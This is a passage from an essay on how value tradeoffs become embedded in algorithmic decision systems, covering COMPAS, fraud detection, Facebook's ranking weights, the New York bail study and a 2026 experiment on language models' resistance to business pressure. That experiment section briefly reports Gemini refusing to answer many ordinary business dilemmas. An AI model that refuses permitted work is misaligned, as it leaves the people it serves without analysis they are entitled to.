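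Ending the exemption for contracts might not help much, because inviting comments on rules does little good if officials don't think of their software as containing rules. An official advisory body recommended ending the exemption in 1969, and the Department of Agriculture gave it up voluntarily from 1971 to 2013. In 2002, the department's fraud-detection software still got several shops barred from the food-stamp programme on an assumption that nobody had examined.

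Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to crimes connected with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin, and the court-ordered presentence report included scores from COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending. One of his objections was to how the tool used gender. Wisconsin replied that it gave men and women the same assessment and then compared each offender with a "norming" group of their own gender. The vendor's manual lists eight comparison groups, four male and four female, but the courts never established how the comparison affected a score.

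Taking account of gender may make predictions more accurate for both men and women, but equal treatment under the law is a reason to leave it out. A legislature could have debated this tradeoff, but Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that anyone in Wisconsin's government had, and concluded that the state left the matter to the vendor. When Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, the federal government's lawyer conceded that using gender in sentencing raised a serious constitutional question, but advised against taking this case because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. The Court declined to hear it.

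Wisconsin was not unusual in knowing so little. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a 2018 study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent open-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, could supply both its algorithm, with every factor and weight, and substantial detail about how developers had built it. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to address or how to tell whether it had succeeded. Some officials may have discussed these questions without writing anything down, but courts and voters cannot examine a discussion that nobody recorded.

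### Five design decisions that set policy

Mulligan and Bamberger identify five kinds of design decision that can embed policy, and weights and thresholds are only some of them.

The preferences in a system start with the task it optimises for and the assumptions behind that task. One system looked for food-stamp fraud in records of the debit cards on which the government pays the benefit. It flagged large purchases made minutes apart, payments in whole dollars, and households that made several unusually large purchases in a month. On that basis the Department of Agriculture disqualified several grocery shops that served mostly Muslim East African communities. A reporter, Florangela Davila, found ordinary explanations. Women in these communities often shopped in groups of two or three. Many families had no car, so they bought a lot at once, sometimes a whole goat for $150 to freeze and eat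 over several weeks. Customers also ordered halal meat by the dollar instead of by the pound, which produced the whole-dollar payments.

The software had treated one pattern of shopping as normal for everybody. That was a mistake of fact, but correcting it involves a tradeoff. A single model for the whole country is simpler to run but concentrates its errors on small groups whose habits differ from the majority's. Separate models would spread the errors more evenly, but somebody would have to decide which groups get their own.

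The second kind of decision is what to predict. Nobody can observe every crime that a released prisoner commits, so developers of reoffending tools predict re-arrest instead. Police have historically patrolled communities of colour more heavily, so re-arrest overstates the risk for people who live there, much as predicted cost understated illness among Black patients in Optum's system.

Developers also choose a type of model. PredPol, a program that dozens of American police departments bought to decide where to patrol, uses mathematics from the study of earthquakes. It divides crimes into background events and "aftershocks" of earlier crimes, which fade with time and distance. Mulligan and Bamberger doubt that burglaries behave this way. They also point out that the police record only some crimes, while seismometers record tremors whether or not anyone reports them.

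The fourth way is through the choice of training data. Reviewers of COMPAS for California's prison system objected that the available formulas came from a sample of New York probationers, and that Californian data on the tool left out eight groups of inmates who might have had greater needs. They recommended against using the tool. Wisconsin had been advised to test it on the state's own population but hadn't done so when it sentenced Loomis.

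A preference function can also escape governance through the way staff and software work together, including through default settings. Amazon shipped its face-recognition service, Rekognition, with a confidence threshold of 80%, while its documentation recommended 99% or more for many police uses. The American Civil Liberties Union used the default in its test on members of Congress and got 28 false matches. If the confidence score were a true probability, the threshold formula would treat a false match as being as bad as four missed matches at the 80% setting, and as bad as 99 at the 99% setting. Confidence scores for faces needn't be true probabilities, so these ratios are only illustrative, but a police force that never reviews the setting has accepted Amazon's default without discussing either kind of error.

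Rules for staff can have a similar effect. If a judge must explain on the record any departure from a risk score, following the score becomes easier, and a judge who releases someone despite a high score takes the blame for any later crime.

A preference function can escape governance even when no vendor is involved. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review describes Australia's robodebt scheme, which the government began in 2015 to recover overpaid benefits. Officials had previously used data matching to find gaps between the income people reported and the income the tax office had assessed, and then investigated each case. The new system treated every gap as an overpayment, sent a demand, and left recipients to prove otherwise, some of them for payments up to seven years old. By 2019 it had identified more than 734,000 supposed overpayments, worth about 2 billion Australian dollars, but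 hundreds of thousands of people had been entitled to the money. The government had in effect set the threshold for acting at any discrepancy at all, which makes sense only if a wrongful demand does almost no harm compared with a missed debt.

Mulligan and Bamberger stretch the word "policy" by applying it to all of these decisions. Whether crimes spread like aftershocks is an empirical question that a public vote wouldn't answer. Their proposal partly allows for this, because they want agencies to draw on technical expertise as well as public participation. (They also want "contestable design", meaning software that exposes its value-laden settings to the people who use it.) But it takes different people to catch the two failures. A statistician could have told Wisconsin that nobody had tested COMPAS on its population, but not how much accuracy to give up for equal treatment.

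### Three reasons nobody can read the setting

Critics often call such systems black boxes. Mulligan and Bamberger, drawing on the sociologist Jenna Burrell, distinguish three causes of this opacity, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

Some settings are secret. Vendors claim their designs as trade secrets, and public bodies have relied on those claims to refuse records requests. Other public bodies have refused out of concern that people who knew the rules might game them. A contract that requires disclosure can address trade secrecy, but not the concern about gaming.

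Officials may also lack the skill to understand the material they receive. A purchasing officer with the full source code of a station-planning program would probably not find the rural weight in it, or recognise that rescaling the scores had changed what the weight meant. The remedy is staff with that skill, and Mulligan and Bamberger suggest a central team that agencies could share.

The third cause defeats even the developers. A complex model may have learned so many interacting patterns that nobody can follow how it reached a particular score. Neither disclosure nor training solves this. (Human officials can be hard to read as well, which supporters of automation make much of.)

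Many of the settings in dispute don't have the third kind of opacity, which is usually what people mean when they defend a system by saying that nobody can explain it. The threshold on a face-matching program is a single number applied after the unreadable part has run. A board can choose between 80% and 99% by looking at how many false matches and missed matches each produces, without knowing how the model compares two faces. The same is true of the choice between predicting cost and predicting illness. Preferences a model picks up in training are harder to oversee, since there may be no separate number to find.

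### Who answers for the result

A setting that nobody chose openly is also useful to anyone who would rather not defend it. Rubel, Castro and Pham call this "agency laundering" in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*. People launder their agency when they fail to account properly for something they are morally responsible for, because they have given a process or another party a causal role in it and obscured their own role by crediting that process or party with qualities such as neutrality or reliability.

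In their model case, which involves no computer, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so, but fears the anger of those who teach it. The head appoints a committee of people who are certain to vote for abolition, then tells the objectors that the committee decided. Abolition may have been right, but the head wrongs colleagues who are entitled to the head's reasons and can't get them, because the only decision they can see is the one to form a committee. If the head had delegated out of a sincere commitment to shared governance, even knowing how the vote would go, it would not be laundering, because forming the committee would be the only act the head had to explain.

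Houston's school district is a clear public example of a preference function in software escaping governance. From 2012 it used a proprietary score called EVAAS, which estimates a teacher's contribution from pupils' test results, to remove teachers it considered ineffective. Teachers couldn't audit their scores. The district told them it would not correct an individual mistake, because changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the whole analysis and might change everyone else's scores. The district defended the program as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, but pupils' progress differs from one teacher's effect on it, and the American Statistical Association had warned that rankings from such measures are unstable. "You were ineffective" was therefore a poor explanation of why the district dismissed a teacher. The teachers sued, a federal court sided with them on due process,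 and the district settled, agreeing to stop dismissing teachers mainly because of their scores.

The definition also covers some corporate conduct but not similar conduct. Uber reminds drivers how close they are to an earnings goal, and openly says it does so to keep them driving. It has also alerted drivers to likely periods of "surge" pricing, when fares rise because cars are scarce. So many drivers may respond that the higher fares disappear. Uber's chief executive said the market was setting surge prices. Rubel and colleagues count only the surge alerts as laundering, because Uber designed the pricing system and sent the alerts, then referred disappointed drivers to the market.

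The idea of laundering is harder to apply without clear intent. The head of department knew what the committee would do, but Wisconsin's officials seem not to have known how COMPAS used gender. Rubel and colleagues hold that negligent people can launder too, and that people are responsible for what they could reasonably have found out. On that reading, a public body that never asks the vendor about the software's settings has no excuse. The charge then covers much ordinary purchasing, and "laundering" seems a strong word for that kind of negligence.

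Rubel and colleagues also disagree, in effect, with Mulligan and Bamberger about Loomis. In that case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges see COMPAS scores but not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It required judges to support the sentence with independent factors and every report with a score to include warnings about the tool's limits. Rubel and colleagues regard this as a model of how to avoid laundering, because the trial judge remains answerable for the sentence. Mulligan and Bamberger doubt that a judge can do much with a warning that the tool has not been validated locally.

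Both can be right, because they concern different decisions. The ruling makes a judge responsible for one defendant's sentence, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for the use of gender in thousands of scores. A judge who sees one case at a time can't easily notice the pattern.

### Facebook's ranking weights

Private companies don't have to hold a public rulemaking, and few disclose their weights. Facebook's news feed is an exception because Frances Haugen, a former employee, released documents that show its weights.

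In December 2017, after commenting and sharing had fallen, Facebook planned to rank posts by a new measure, "meaningful social interactions", which gave different points to likes, comments and other responses (Metz, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* reconstructs the formula. A machine-learning model predicts the probability that a user will respond to a post in each of several ways. Staff set a weight for each type of response by hand, and the post's score is the weighted sum of the probabilities, adjusted for how close the user is to the poster.

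*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post investigation, reports the weights in Facebook's ranking formula. From 2017, each emoji reaction, including the angry face, counted as much as five likes. A reply could count as much as 30 likes, and the weight on live video could go as high as 600. In a hypothetical example, one post has a 10% chance of a like from a given user and no chance of an angry reaction, and another has a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of an angry reaction. If an angry reaction counts as five likes, the first post scores 0.10 and the second scores 0.02 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.17, so the second ranks higher. It stays ahead until the weight on angry reactions falls below about 2.7.

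Facebook told the news site Mashable in 2017 that reactions counted "a little more than likes". Publishers had to work out the rest from how their posts performed. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to a senior Facebook official in autumn 2018 to say that the most divisive material was going viral, which gave publishers a reason to make more of it.

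Facebook staff knew the weights and argued about them. In 2018 the company reduced the weight of each reaction to that of four likes. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and other low-quality posts, and by July staff were circulating a proposal to lower the weight of several reactions or drop them from the score. The proposal depended on senior managers accepting that different emotions could have different values, and the company rejected the worldwide version at the last minute. Another attempt later that year failed. Mark Zuckerberg resisted many of the ranking changes researchers suggested because he feared they would reduce engagement, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook*, which draws on memos seen by the Wall Street Journal. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of all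 reactions to one and a half likes, and that September it set the weight of anger to zero.

Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on the site did not fall. If that finding is right, executives had been protecting a tradeoff that didn't exist, because the old weight lowered quality without raising engagement and so was not Pareto-efficient on those two aims.

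The episode only partly supports showing tradeoffs to people. Outsiders couldn't contest a number they had never seen, and the people who could change it were those whose business depended on engagement. But those people were shown the tradeoff more than once and kept the weight. Merrill and Oremus attribute the later change to accumulating research. Publishing the weight in 2017 also wouldn't have told the public what effects it would have. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that engineers have very little control over the effects of recommendation algorithms, and notes that Facebook introduced the new measure to favour friends and family but found that it rewarded outrage.

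Even Facebook's safeguards depended on how it calculated scores for posts. When the company judged a post harmful, it could halve the post's score. Most posts scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Posts with scores that high stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

### Preferences that come with a language model

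A company that buys advice from a language model inherits the model's preferences, which are harder to inspect because they are not written down as a list of weights. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, tried to measure such preferences from outside the model.

Vendors put their models through alignment training, which steers a model towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm. A company that buys access can write its own instructions, and its staff can phrase their questions as they like, but none of them can undo that training. Park's "behavioural feasible set" is the range of recommendations that remains reachable. If someone asks a model the same question many times, the answers form a distribution, say 90% for option B and 10% for option A. Park supposes that instructions can move this distribution only a limited distance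 from where it normally sits, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard gauge of how far apart two distributions are. To bring a model that normally picks B with probability p down to an even split, the limit must be at least

½ ln [1 ÷ (4p(1 − p))].

The value is 0.51 when p is 0.9, 1.61 when p is 0.99, and 2.76 when p is 0.999. The more strongly a model initially prefers an option, the larger this value must be for its recommendation to change.

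For the experiment, Park wrote 20 business dilemmas with two options each. In one, tests at a food factory show contamination below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either (A) keep producing and monitor the levels or (B) stop and find the source. In every dilemma, B was the option that fitted vendors' published values. Each model answered with no added context and then under three kinds of pressure towards A: a duty to shareholders, a financial crisis, and threats from competitors. Park collected 50 answers for every combination, and counted a reversal when a model chose B at least half the time without pressure but less than half the time with it.

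| Model | Dilemmas where it favoured B without pressure | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

The two vendors' models differed most on harm to third parties, where GPT-5 mini reversed in seven of nine cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in one. Neither model reversed on physical safety or honesty.

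A second experiment used only the two versions of Llama, before and after alignment training. Each ranked five groups (shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability) by priority in eight generic decisions, such as how to cut costs. The model put shareholders first 69% of the time before training and 28% after, while the figure for customers rose from 8% to 42%. The average ranking was about as far from equal treatment as before, so training changed which groups the model favoured without making it more even-handed. A manager who asks either version for a ranking gets a preference function with it, and cannot tell which one without a test like this. The manager keeps formal authority (the recognised right to decide), but some of the real authority (effective control over what is decided) may have passed to the vendor.

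The reversal rates make the effect of training on Llama look larger than it was. In the ten dilemmas where the untrained Llama favoured B, it did so only 58% of the time on average, and pressure lowered that to 43%. The trained version went from 92% to 82%. These shifts, 15 points and 10, are similar, but the untrained model started much closer to 50%, where a small shift can reverse a preference. GPT-5 mini moved furthest, from 100% to 74%, without reversing. The untrained Llama had learned to continue text, not to follow instructions, so its near-even answers may reflect indifference to the question more than openness to the company's reasons. Park would answer, fairly, that training also sets the starting point, but "flexible" is still too strong a word for the untrained model.

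The results also may not extend to other models or prompts. The Llama model has only 8 billion parameters, and the two commercial models are among the cheaper ones vendors sold in 2025. Park left Google's Gemini out of the main analysis because it refused to answer many of the dilemmas, so the table omits what may have been the most rigid system. The prompts were deliberately simple, with a sentence or two of pressure and no company policy, legal advice or data attached. A model that doesn't change its answer when someone mentions shareholders might change it when shown a regulator's guidance. Park concludes that better prompting cannot solve the problem, but the experiment tried only three short prompts and did not measure the limit of what prompting can do.

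Some of the rigidity is also intended. Park based the safety dilemmas on cases like the Ford Pinto, Boeing's 737 MAX and a salmonella outbreak at a peanut company. Few people would want an adviser that recommends shipping the product once it hears that competitors are gaining ground. Park accepts that a vendor can't increase either safety or flexibility without reducing the other. Cases are harder when the company has good reason to depart from the default. Park imagines an organisation with a legal duty to ration scarce medical resources by clinical criteria, using a model whose training against discrimination stops it from endorsing the result, but the experiments include no real example of such a case.

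Park also suggests that companies may come to welcome the constraint. When departments disagree about how to weigh safety against speed, or one group's claims against another's, a model that always makes the tradeoff the same way can settle the dispute without anyone having to overrule a colleague. Companies would then hand over the decisions in which the vendor's values matter most, and might lose the habit of resolving such disputes themselves. Park offers this as a conjecture and did not study any companies to test it.

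## The case for encoding preferences and applying them by machine

Wisconsin couldn't explain how COMPAS took gender into account, but it couldn't have explained how its judges did either. People who favour putting preferences into software start from this comparison. They accept much of the criticism of hidden settings and careless purchasing, and conclude that organisations should write their preferences down properly and let a machine apply them. Without a number in a program, they say, the tradeoff depends on whatever unstated weights the staff on duty apply.

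### An objective that people can read and test

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, argues that courts can examine a decision more closely when software is involved. When a firm turns down a woman for a job, a court that wants to know why must rely largely on what the managers say, and they may lie or may not know their own motives. If software ranked the applicants, the court can ask what outcome the developers chose to predict, which facts about applicants they included and how they trained the program. It can also run the same application through the program twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's, and compare the scores, which it can't do with a manager's decision.

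Software is also easier to correct. Once critics knew that Optum's program predicted the cost of care, they knew what to change, and a better target would alter every patient's score at once. Changing the habits of several thousand doctors would take much longer.

None of this requires anyone to follow the calculation inside the program. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, an article on whether people have a right to a human decision, Cox (2026) cites the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr's distinction between "fishbowl" and "reasoned" transparency. Fishbowl transparency lets outsiders watch what officials do, while reasoned transparency obliges officials to give reasons for it. The disclosures that Nyrup and colleagues want from public bodies would do much to provide reasoned transparency.

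Cox adds that even honest and wise people can give poor explanations. Judges are sometimes unsure which theory of judging is correct. A judge who handles that doubt rationally considers several theories and how serious a mistake a ruling would be under each, but the published opinion often omits this reasoning. The stated reasons then differ from the ones that decided the case, so Cox concludes that a demand for explanations gives human judges no advantage.

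The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that automated decisions should be compared with those of organisations, not lone individuals. Organisations usually decide on jobs, loans and university places through formal rules, with several people involved and often some way to challenge the result. They adopted these procedures because individuals are inconsistent and their reasoning is hard to discern. Software should therefore have to improve on a well-run office, which is a higher standard than improving on one inconsistent official. Still, an office manual that tells planners to "have regard to rural needs" leaves each planner to decide how much weight to give those needs, whereas software that calculates a weighted sum can't run until someone has set that weight.

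A readable objective helps only if someone with the power to change it reads it. Facebook's staff could read the weight on angry reactions, but for years their managers rejected proposals to lower it. Public bodies have a further problem, which Engstrom (2024) traces to law in *The Automated State*. American courts mostly decline to review an agency's choice of whom to investigate, because they don't want judges to set the agency's priorities. A program that selects people for investigation could therefore have a clear objective that no court would examine. The four scholars accept that the benefits of software aren't automatic, and they want rules that require developers to keep the records an investigator would need.

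### Treating like cases alike

The second argument concerns what Sunstein calls noise, unwanted variation in judgments. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared asylum decisions in American immigration courts. In Miami, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. Differences between the applicants can hardly explain a gap that wide.

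Such inconsistency means that similar people get different treatment for no reason, and it stops people from planning because they can't tell what the decision will depend on. A program applies one rule to everyone until somebody changes it. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, whom Cox quotes, compares rules in code to a commitment made in advance, which makes it harder for an official to favour a friend or punish an enemy.

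However, a consistent rule can still be arbitrary. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* draws on Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman for this point and gives the example of a coach who picks a running team by the colour of the runners' shoes. The rule has no sensible basis, even if the coach applies it to every runner.

Consistency reduces harm only if the rate applied is close enough to the right one. Suppose an ambulance board has decided that one minute of mean response time is worth five minutes of rural response time, but four planners, each handling different districts, actually use rates of 3, 4, 6 and 7. Their rates are right on average, but the stations a district gets depend on its planner. If the harm grows with the square of the error, a common assumption, the planners' average harm is (4 + 1 + 1 + 4) ÷ 4 = 2.5. A program that always uses 6 does less harm than the planners,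 at 1, but one that always uses 7 does more, at 4.

The program's errors also fall on the same people every time, whereas someone who loses before one official may win before another. Engstrom describes Michigan's MiDAS program, which wrongly flagged thousands of people for unemployment fraud and gave them only a few days to respond. But a uniform error leaves a pattern that investigators can find, and one change to the program can stop it. Huq argues that human review may rescue one person, while fixing the machine protects everyone who comes later. That argument is good where somebody does fix the machine, but Robodebt ran for years without such a fix.

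Turning a policy into code can also introduce errors. Programmers may misread the policy, or settle an ambiguity that legislators left open. The chapter describes a program that decided whether sick people were eligible for a state-paid carer. The form asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one patient because the patient was an amputee. The program could apply its rule consistently to the answers, but the form had no place to record the amputation.

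### The New York bail study

A much larger test of people against software comes from bail hearings in New York City, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. State law at the time required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, call this prediction extremely difficult, even for experienced judges.

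In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used records of 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Judges had released about three-quarters of them. The researchers trained a program to predict failure to appear from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, without using race, and tested it on cases not used in training. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the program rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed court.

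Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if judges had released them, which makes it hard to compare the program with the judges. Kleinberg and colleagues could partly get round this because the courts assigned cases to judges almost at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour they could observe, and used the program to pick the riskiest for detention until the release rate matched that of stricter judges. The program's choices prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges' choices had.

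To estimate the effect on the whole city, the researchers had to assume that detained defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar records. On that assumption, the program could cut missed court dates (which the paper calls "crime" for short) by up to 24.7% without jailing any more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without any more missed dates. Arrests for new crimes, including violent ones, also fell in the simulations.

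If these figures are right, the judges' decisions were not Pareto-efficient. Better predictions could have provided both more liberty and more reliable attendance at court, while people had been arguing about how much of one to give up for the other. The program improves the options, but the two results are different points on a new frontier, with many others between them. A city still has to decide how much weight to give each goal, and therefore how many people to detain.

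Kleinberg and colleagues also found evidence that inconsistency caused part of the problem. They trained a second program to predict what judges would do and used its predictions to decide the cases. The program outperformed the judges, presumably because it reproduced their general habits without the variation from one day or courtroom to the next.

The comparison depends heavily on what judges were trying to do. It treats every missed court date as equally bad and, for the most part, every detention as equally harmful. A judge might release a risky defendant because he is the only person looking after a small child. The study would count that release as a mistake, although the judge may have predicted the risk correctly and thought it worth taking. Kleinberg and colleagues recognised this difficulty and checked the aims they could measure, such as preventing violent crime and reducing racial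 disparities, but they had no comparable way to check whether judges were acting out of mercy.

In a later paper, Ashesh Rambachan addressed the problem by testing whether a judge's release decisions could be explained by accurate predictions and the judge's own weighting of the two kinds of error, within certain limits. At least 20% of the city's judges failed the test, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, and some of the others may also have made prediction errors. The finding is more modest than the original study's headline numbers suggest, but it is better evidence of error because the test gives judges more room to have their own aims. It is a stronger argument for automating the particular predictions that judges get wrong than for replacing judges altogether.

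### Having to state the price

The bail study also shows that writing its aims down lets an organisation measure how much one limits another. In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues required that Black and Hispanic defendants make up no larger a share of the people jailed than they did under the judges or among defendants as a whole, whichever was lower. On these data, missed court dates still fell by about 23%, compared with 24.7% without the requirement. Officials who had argued about fairness and safety only in general terms would not have known the difference was so small, and some might have rejected the requirement because they expected a much larger one.

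*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* treats the need to make tradeoffs explicit as one of software's main benefits. A hospital can say that it values both efficiency and equal access without admitting that it gives up one for the other. But to train a program, someone has to specify how much longer a patient may wait to improve access for somebody else, and colleagues who disagree can then dispute that number.

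The two sides come closest to agreeing on this claim. Supporters of surfacing also want organisations to be clear about their tradeoffs, but they doubt that one number can express the answer. There is some danger of false precision, because an official who has no view on the right rate will still enter one, and a few years later it may look like considered policy.

Vagueness can also help people reach agreement. Sunstein argued in the 1990s that people who disagree about principles can often agree on what to do in a particular case, and that courts and legislatures depend on such agreements. Rural members of an ambulance board might vote for plan C to protect farmers, while urban members vote for it to avoid a lawsuit. If the chair first made them agree on an exchange rate, they might not agree on any plan. The board can hold a single vote on stations without a rate, but software needs one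 to make thousands of later choices.

### Decisions too fast or too many for people

Some decisions must be made too quickly for anyone to look at the tradeoff. The planning software in a self-driving car repeatedly compares possible paths and, in standard practice, picks the one with the lowest total penalty. Wang lists typical factors in that total, including safety, comfort, progress, staying in the centre of the lane and energy use. Engineers set the weight of each factor by running test scenarios and looking for values that make the car drive reliably. No one claims the weights are an ethical judgment about who should bear which risks.

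Wang thinks that optimisers misrepresent human values and that many of these choices may be hard in the philosophical sense, but concedes that a car shouldn't return them all to the driver. Doing so would defeat the purpose of the car and could create severe safety hazards, because a person who has been looking out of the window would have a fraction of a second to weigh comfort against a stranger's safety. Wang expects the same to hold for automated trading and for some medical and military systems. Using a weighted sum may therefore be safer than interrupting a person, even if it is the wrong model of a hard choice.

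A high volume of decisions has a similar effect when each one allows a little more time. Judges make millions of bail decisions a year, and Just Eat Takeaway's dispatch program repeatedly assigns hundreds of couriers. A manager who had to approve every tradeoff would soon stop reading them before approving. Engstrom also takes seriously the worry that added procedure can weaken an already overcautious government, and that wealthy groups use such procedures more readily than poor ones.

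Speed and volume are reasons for a machine to apply the weights, but they don't show who should choose them. In Wang's example of liver transplants, policymakers choose the weights and a program applies them. Sharing livers over a wider area gives the sickest patients a better chance wherever they live, but longer journeys can damage the organ and cost more. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of possible policies on past American data, including one that ranked all the candidates in the country by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance. They plotted total deaths, regional differences in access and other results for each policy, and left the choice to policymakers. Once policymakers have chosen, a program can rank the candidates as soon as a liver becomes available, when there is no time to debate regional equality.

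### When nobody knows which decision is better

Cox groups many of these points under the name "Better Decision Argument" and credits it mainly to Huq and Coglianese. Critics say that software is biased or treats people without dignity. Huq replies that human officials can do the same, so these complaints show only that people deserve a better decision, whoever or whatever makes it. Developers have already put human values into the software, so the remaining question is whether someone should also exercise judgment once the program is applied to a particular case.

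A rule decided in advance can work badly in some cases. Cox gives the example of driving instructors, who teach people not to swerve for squirrels because a driver who swerves by instinct may end up in a ditch. The rule works badly for kangaroos, and a human driver might realise this on meeting one. A program that can't adapt in this way could still be the better choice if squirrels are common, kangaroos are rare and people often forget the rule.

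Cox objects that the argument assumes somebody knows what "better" means. Engineers and officials may have all the facts and still be unsure how to trade one value against another. The usual advice is to pick the most plausible objective and program that. Cox thinks this advice is irrational.

Suppose a judge is 51% confident in one legal theory and 49% confident in another. The first theory allows a ruling for either side, while the second allows only a ruling for the plaintiff. A ruling for the plaintiff is therefore permitted under both. A program that contains only the first theory might rule for the defendant, which would carry a 49% risk of error for no benefit.

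The other reason is that the stakes can differ between theories. Suppose the judge is now 90% confident in a theory that favours the defendant, under which a mistaken ruling for the plaintiff does only minor harm. The remaining 10% goes to a theory under which a ruling for the defendant is a disaster. If the minor mistake has a harm of 1 and the disaster a harm of 20 (invented figures), ruling for the plaintiff has an expected harm of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and ruling for the defendant has an expected harm of 0.1 × 20 = 2. The judge should rule for the plaintiff, even though the theory that favours the defendant is probably right. By the threshold formula, the judge should follow the less likely theory once its probability exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 20), or about 5%.

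Both errors come from programming one theory as though it were certain. A developer could instead give the program both theories, their probabilities and the arithmetic above. Cox anticipates this and replies that rival theories may not share a scale for harm, or have one at all, in which case nothing justifies the figure of 20. That is a serious problem, but human judges have it too. Their advantage is that a doubtful answer in one case needn't settle every similar case that follows.

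Cox wants people to ask how much to decide at once, which Cox calls the "scope of choice". For self-driving cars, Cox thinks a broad rule is probably right and unavoidable, since human drivers also rely on rules of thumb and the main aim is to avoid dilemmas altogether. Courts have more reason to decide narrowly, because confronting hard cases is part of their job and an unfamiliar case may show that a principle everyone had accepted was doubtful. Newer AI systems might need people to decide less in advance, because they are designed to treat their objective as uncertain and ask people questions as they go. Cox doesn't offer a general method for setting the scope.

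An ambulance service sends out crews all day, and a dispatcher who stopped each time to reconsider how much a minute saved for a rural patient is worth would delay care. But the service moves its stations perhaps once a decade, after months of planning, so neither speed nor volume is a reason to use a stored weight to choose between plans A and C.

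## The case that visibility does not give people authority

An ambulance board with months to choose between plans A and C could do what supporters of surfacing ask, with its members seeing both plans and voting before anything is built. More sceptical critics think the board might still have little say in where the stations go. They doubt that seeing a tradeoff and signing off on it amounts to deciding it.

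### Formal and real authority

This doubt draws on a distinction that the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) make in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's directors but limited control of them, and top executives often rubber-stamp projects their divisions propose.

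In the model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out what the available projects are worth. If the boss finds out, she picks the one she likes best. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because some of the alternatives would be disastrous and she can't tell which. Approving makes sense for her as long as his favourite usually benefits her. Real authority therefore tends to go to whoever has the information, even if everyone behaves reasonably.

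Suppose the ambulance board understands 20% of the proposals that reach it well enough to judge for itself, while the planners, using their software, understand 90%. (These figures are invented, and assume that whether the board understands a proposal is independent of whether the planners do.) The board makes its own decision on 20% of proposals. On another 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, only the planners know which option is best, so the board approves what they suggest. The planners have real authority over these proposals, even though the board has formal authority over all of them. On the remaining 8%, nobody knows which option is best and nothing happens.

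Better software gives the board less reason to study the plans. In the model, the board gains (1 − αe)B from becoming informed, where B is the value the board places on its own favourite plan, e is the chance that the planners have a proposal, and α is the share of B that the board can expect from the planners' favourite. With e at 0.5 and α at 0.8, the gain is 0.6B. If new software raises e to 0.95 and α to 0.9, the gain drops to about 0.15B. A busy board would be right to spend its time on something else, and would control fewer decisions as a result.

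Aghion and Tirole argue that this loss of control can also benefit the boss. Subordinates work harder on proposals when they expect to get their way, so she may do well to take on more than she can supervise. Software doesn't work harder when its proposals are more likely to be approved, so much of this benefit disappears when a program writes them. Aghion and Tirole also assume that the boss knows how closely the subordinate's aims match hers. A board that has never seen the weights in its planning software doesn't know how closely they match its own priorities, so it can't tell whether approving a proposal is sensible.

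### How a board loses control of a choice it can see

A board can lose control before it meets, when the software draws up the list of plans. Choosing six station sites from 40 allows about 3.8 million combinations, and the board might see three. If all three put five stations in town, rural patients will still wait, whichever one members vote for. Park argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the tradeoffs can gain real authority even if managers still sign off on the decision. Bought software adds a further layer, which Park calls "stacked delegation". The board hands judgment to a program, and the vendor sets limits on the program that the board can't change.

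The way the screen presents the plans can also influence the choice. It might list plan A first, preselect it, and describe it as two minutes faster for the average patient. It could just as accurately describe plan A as ten minutes slower for the rural patients who wait longest. Park cites earlier research in which defaults and framing steered decisions regardless of content, but experiments are needed to find out how much they do so when people examine a tradeoff.

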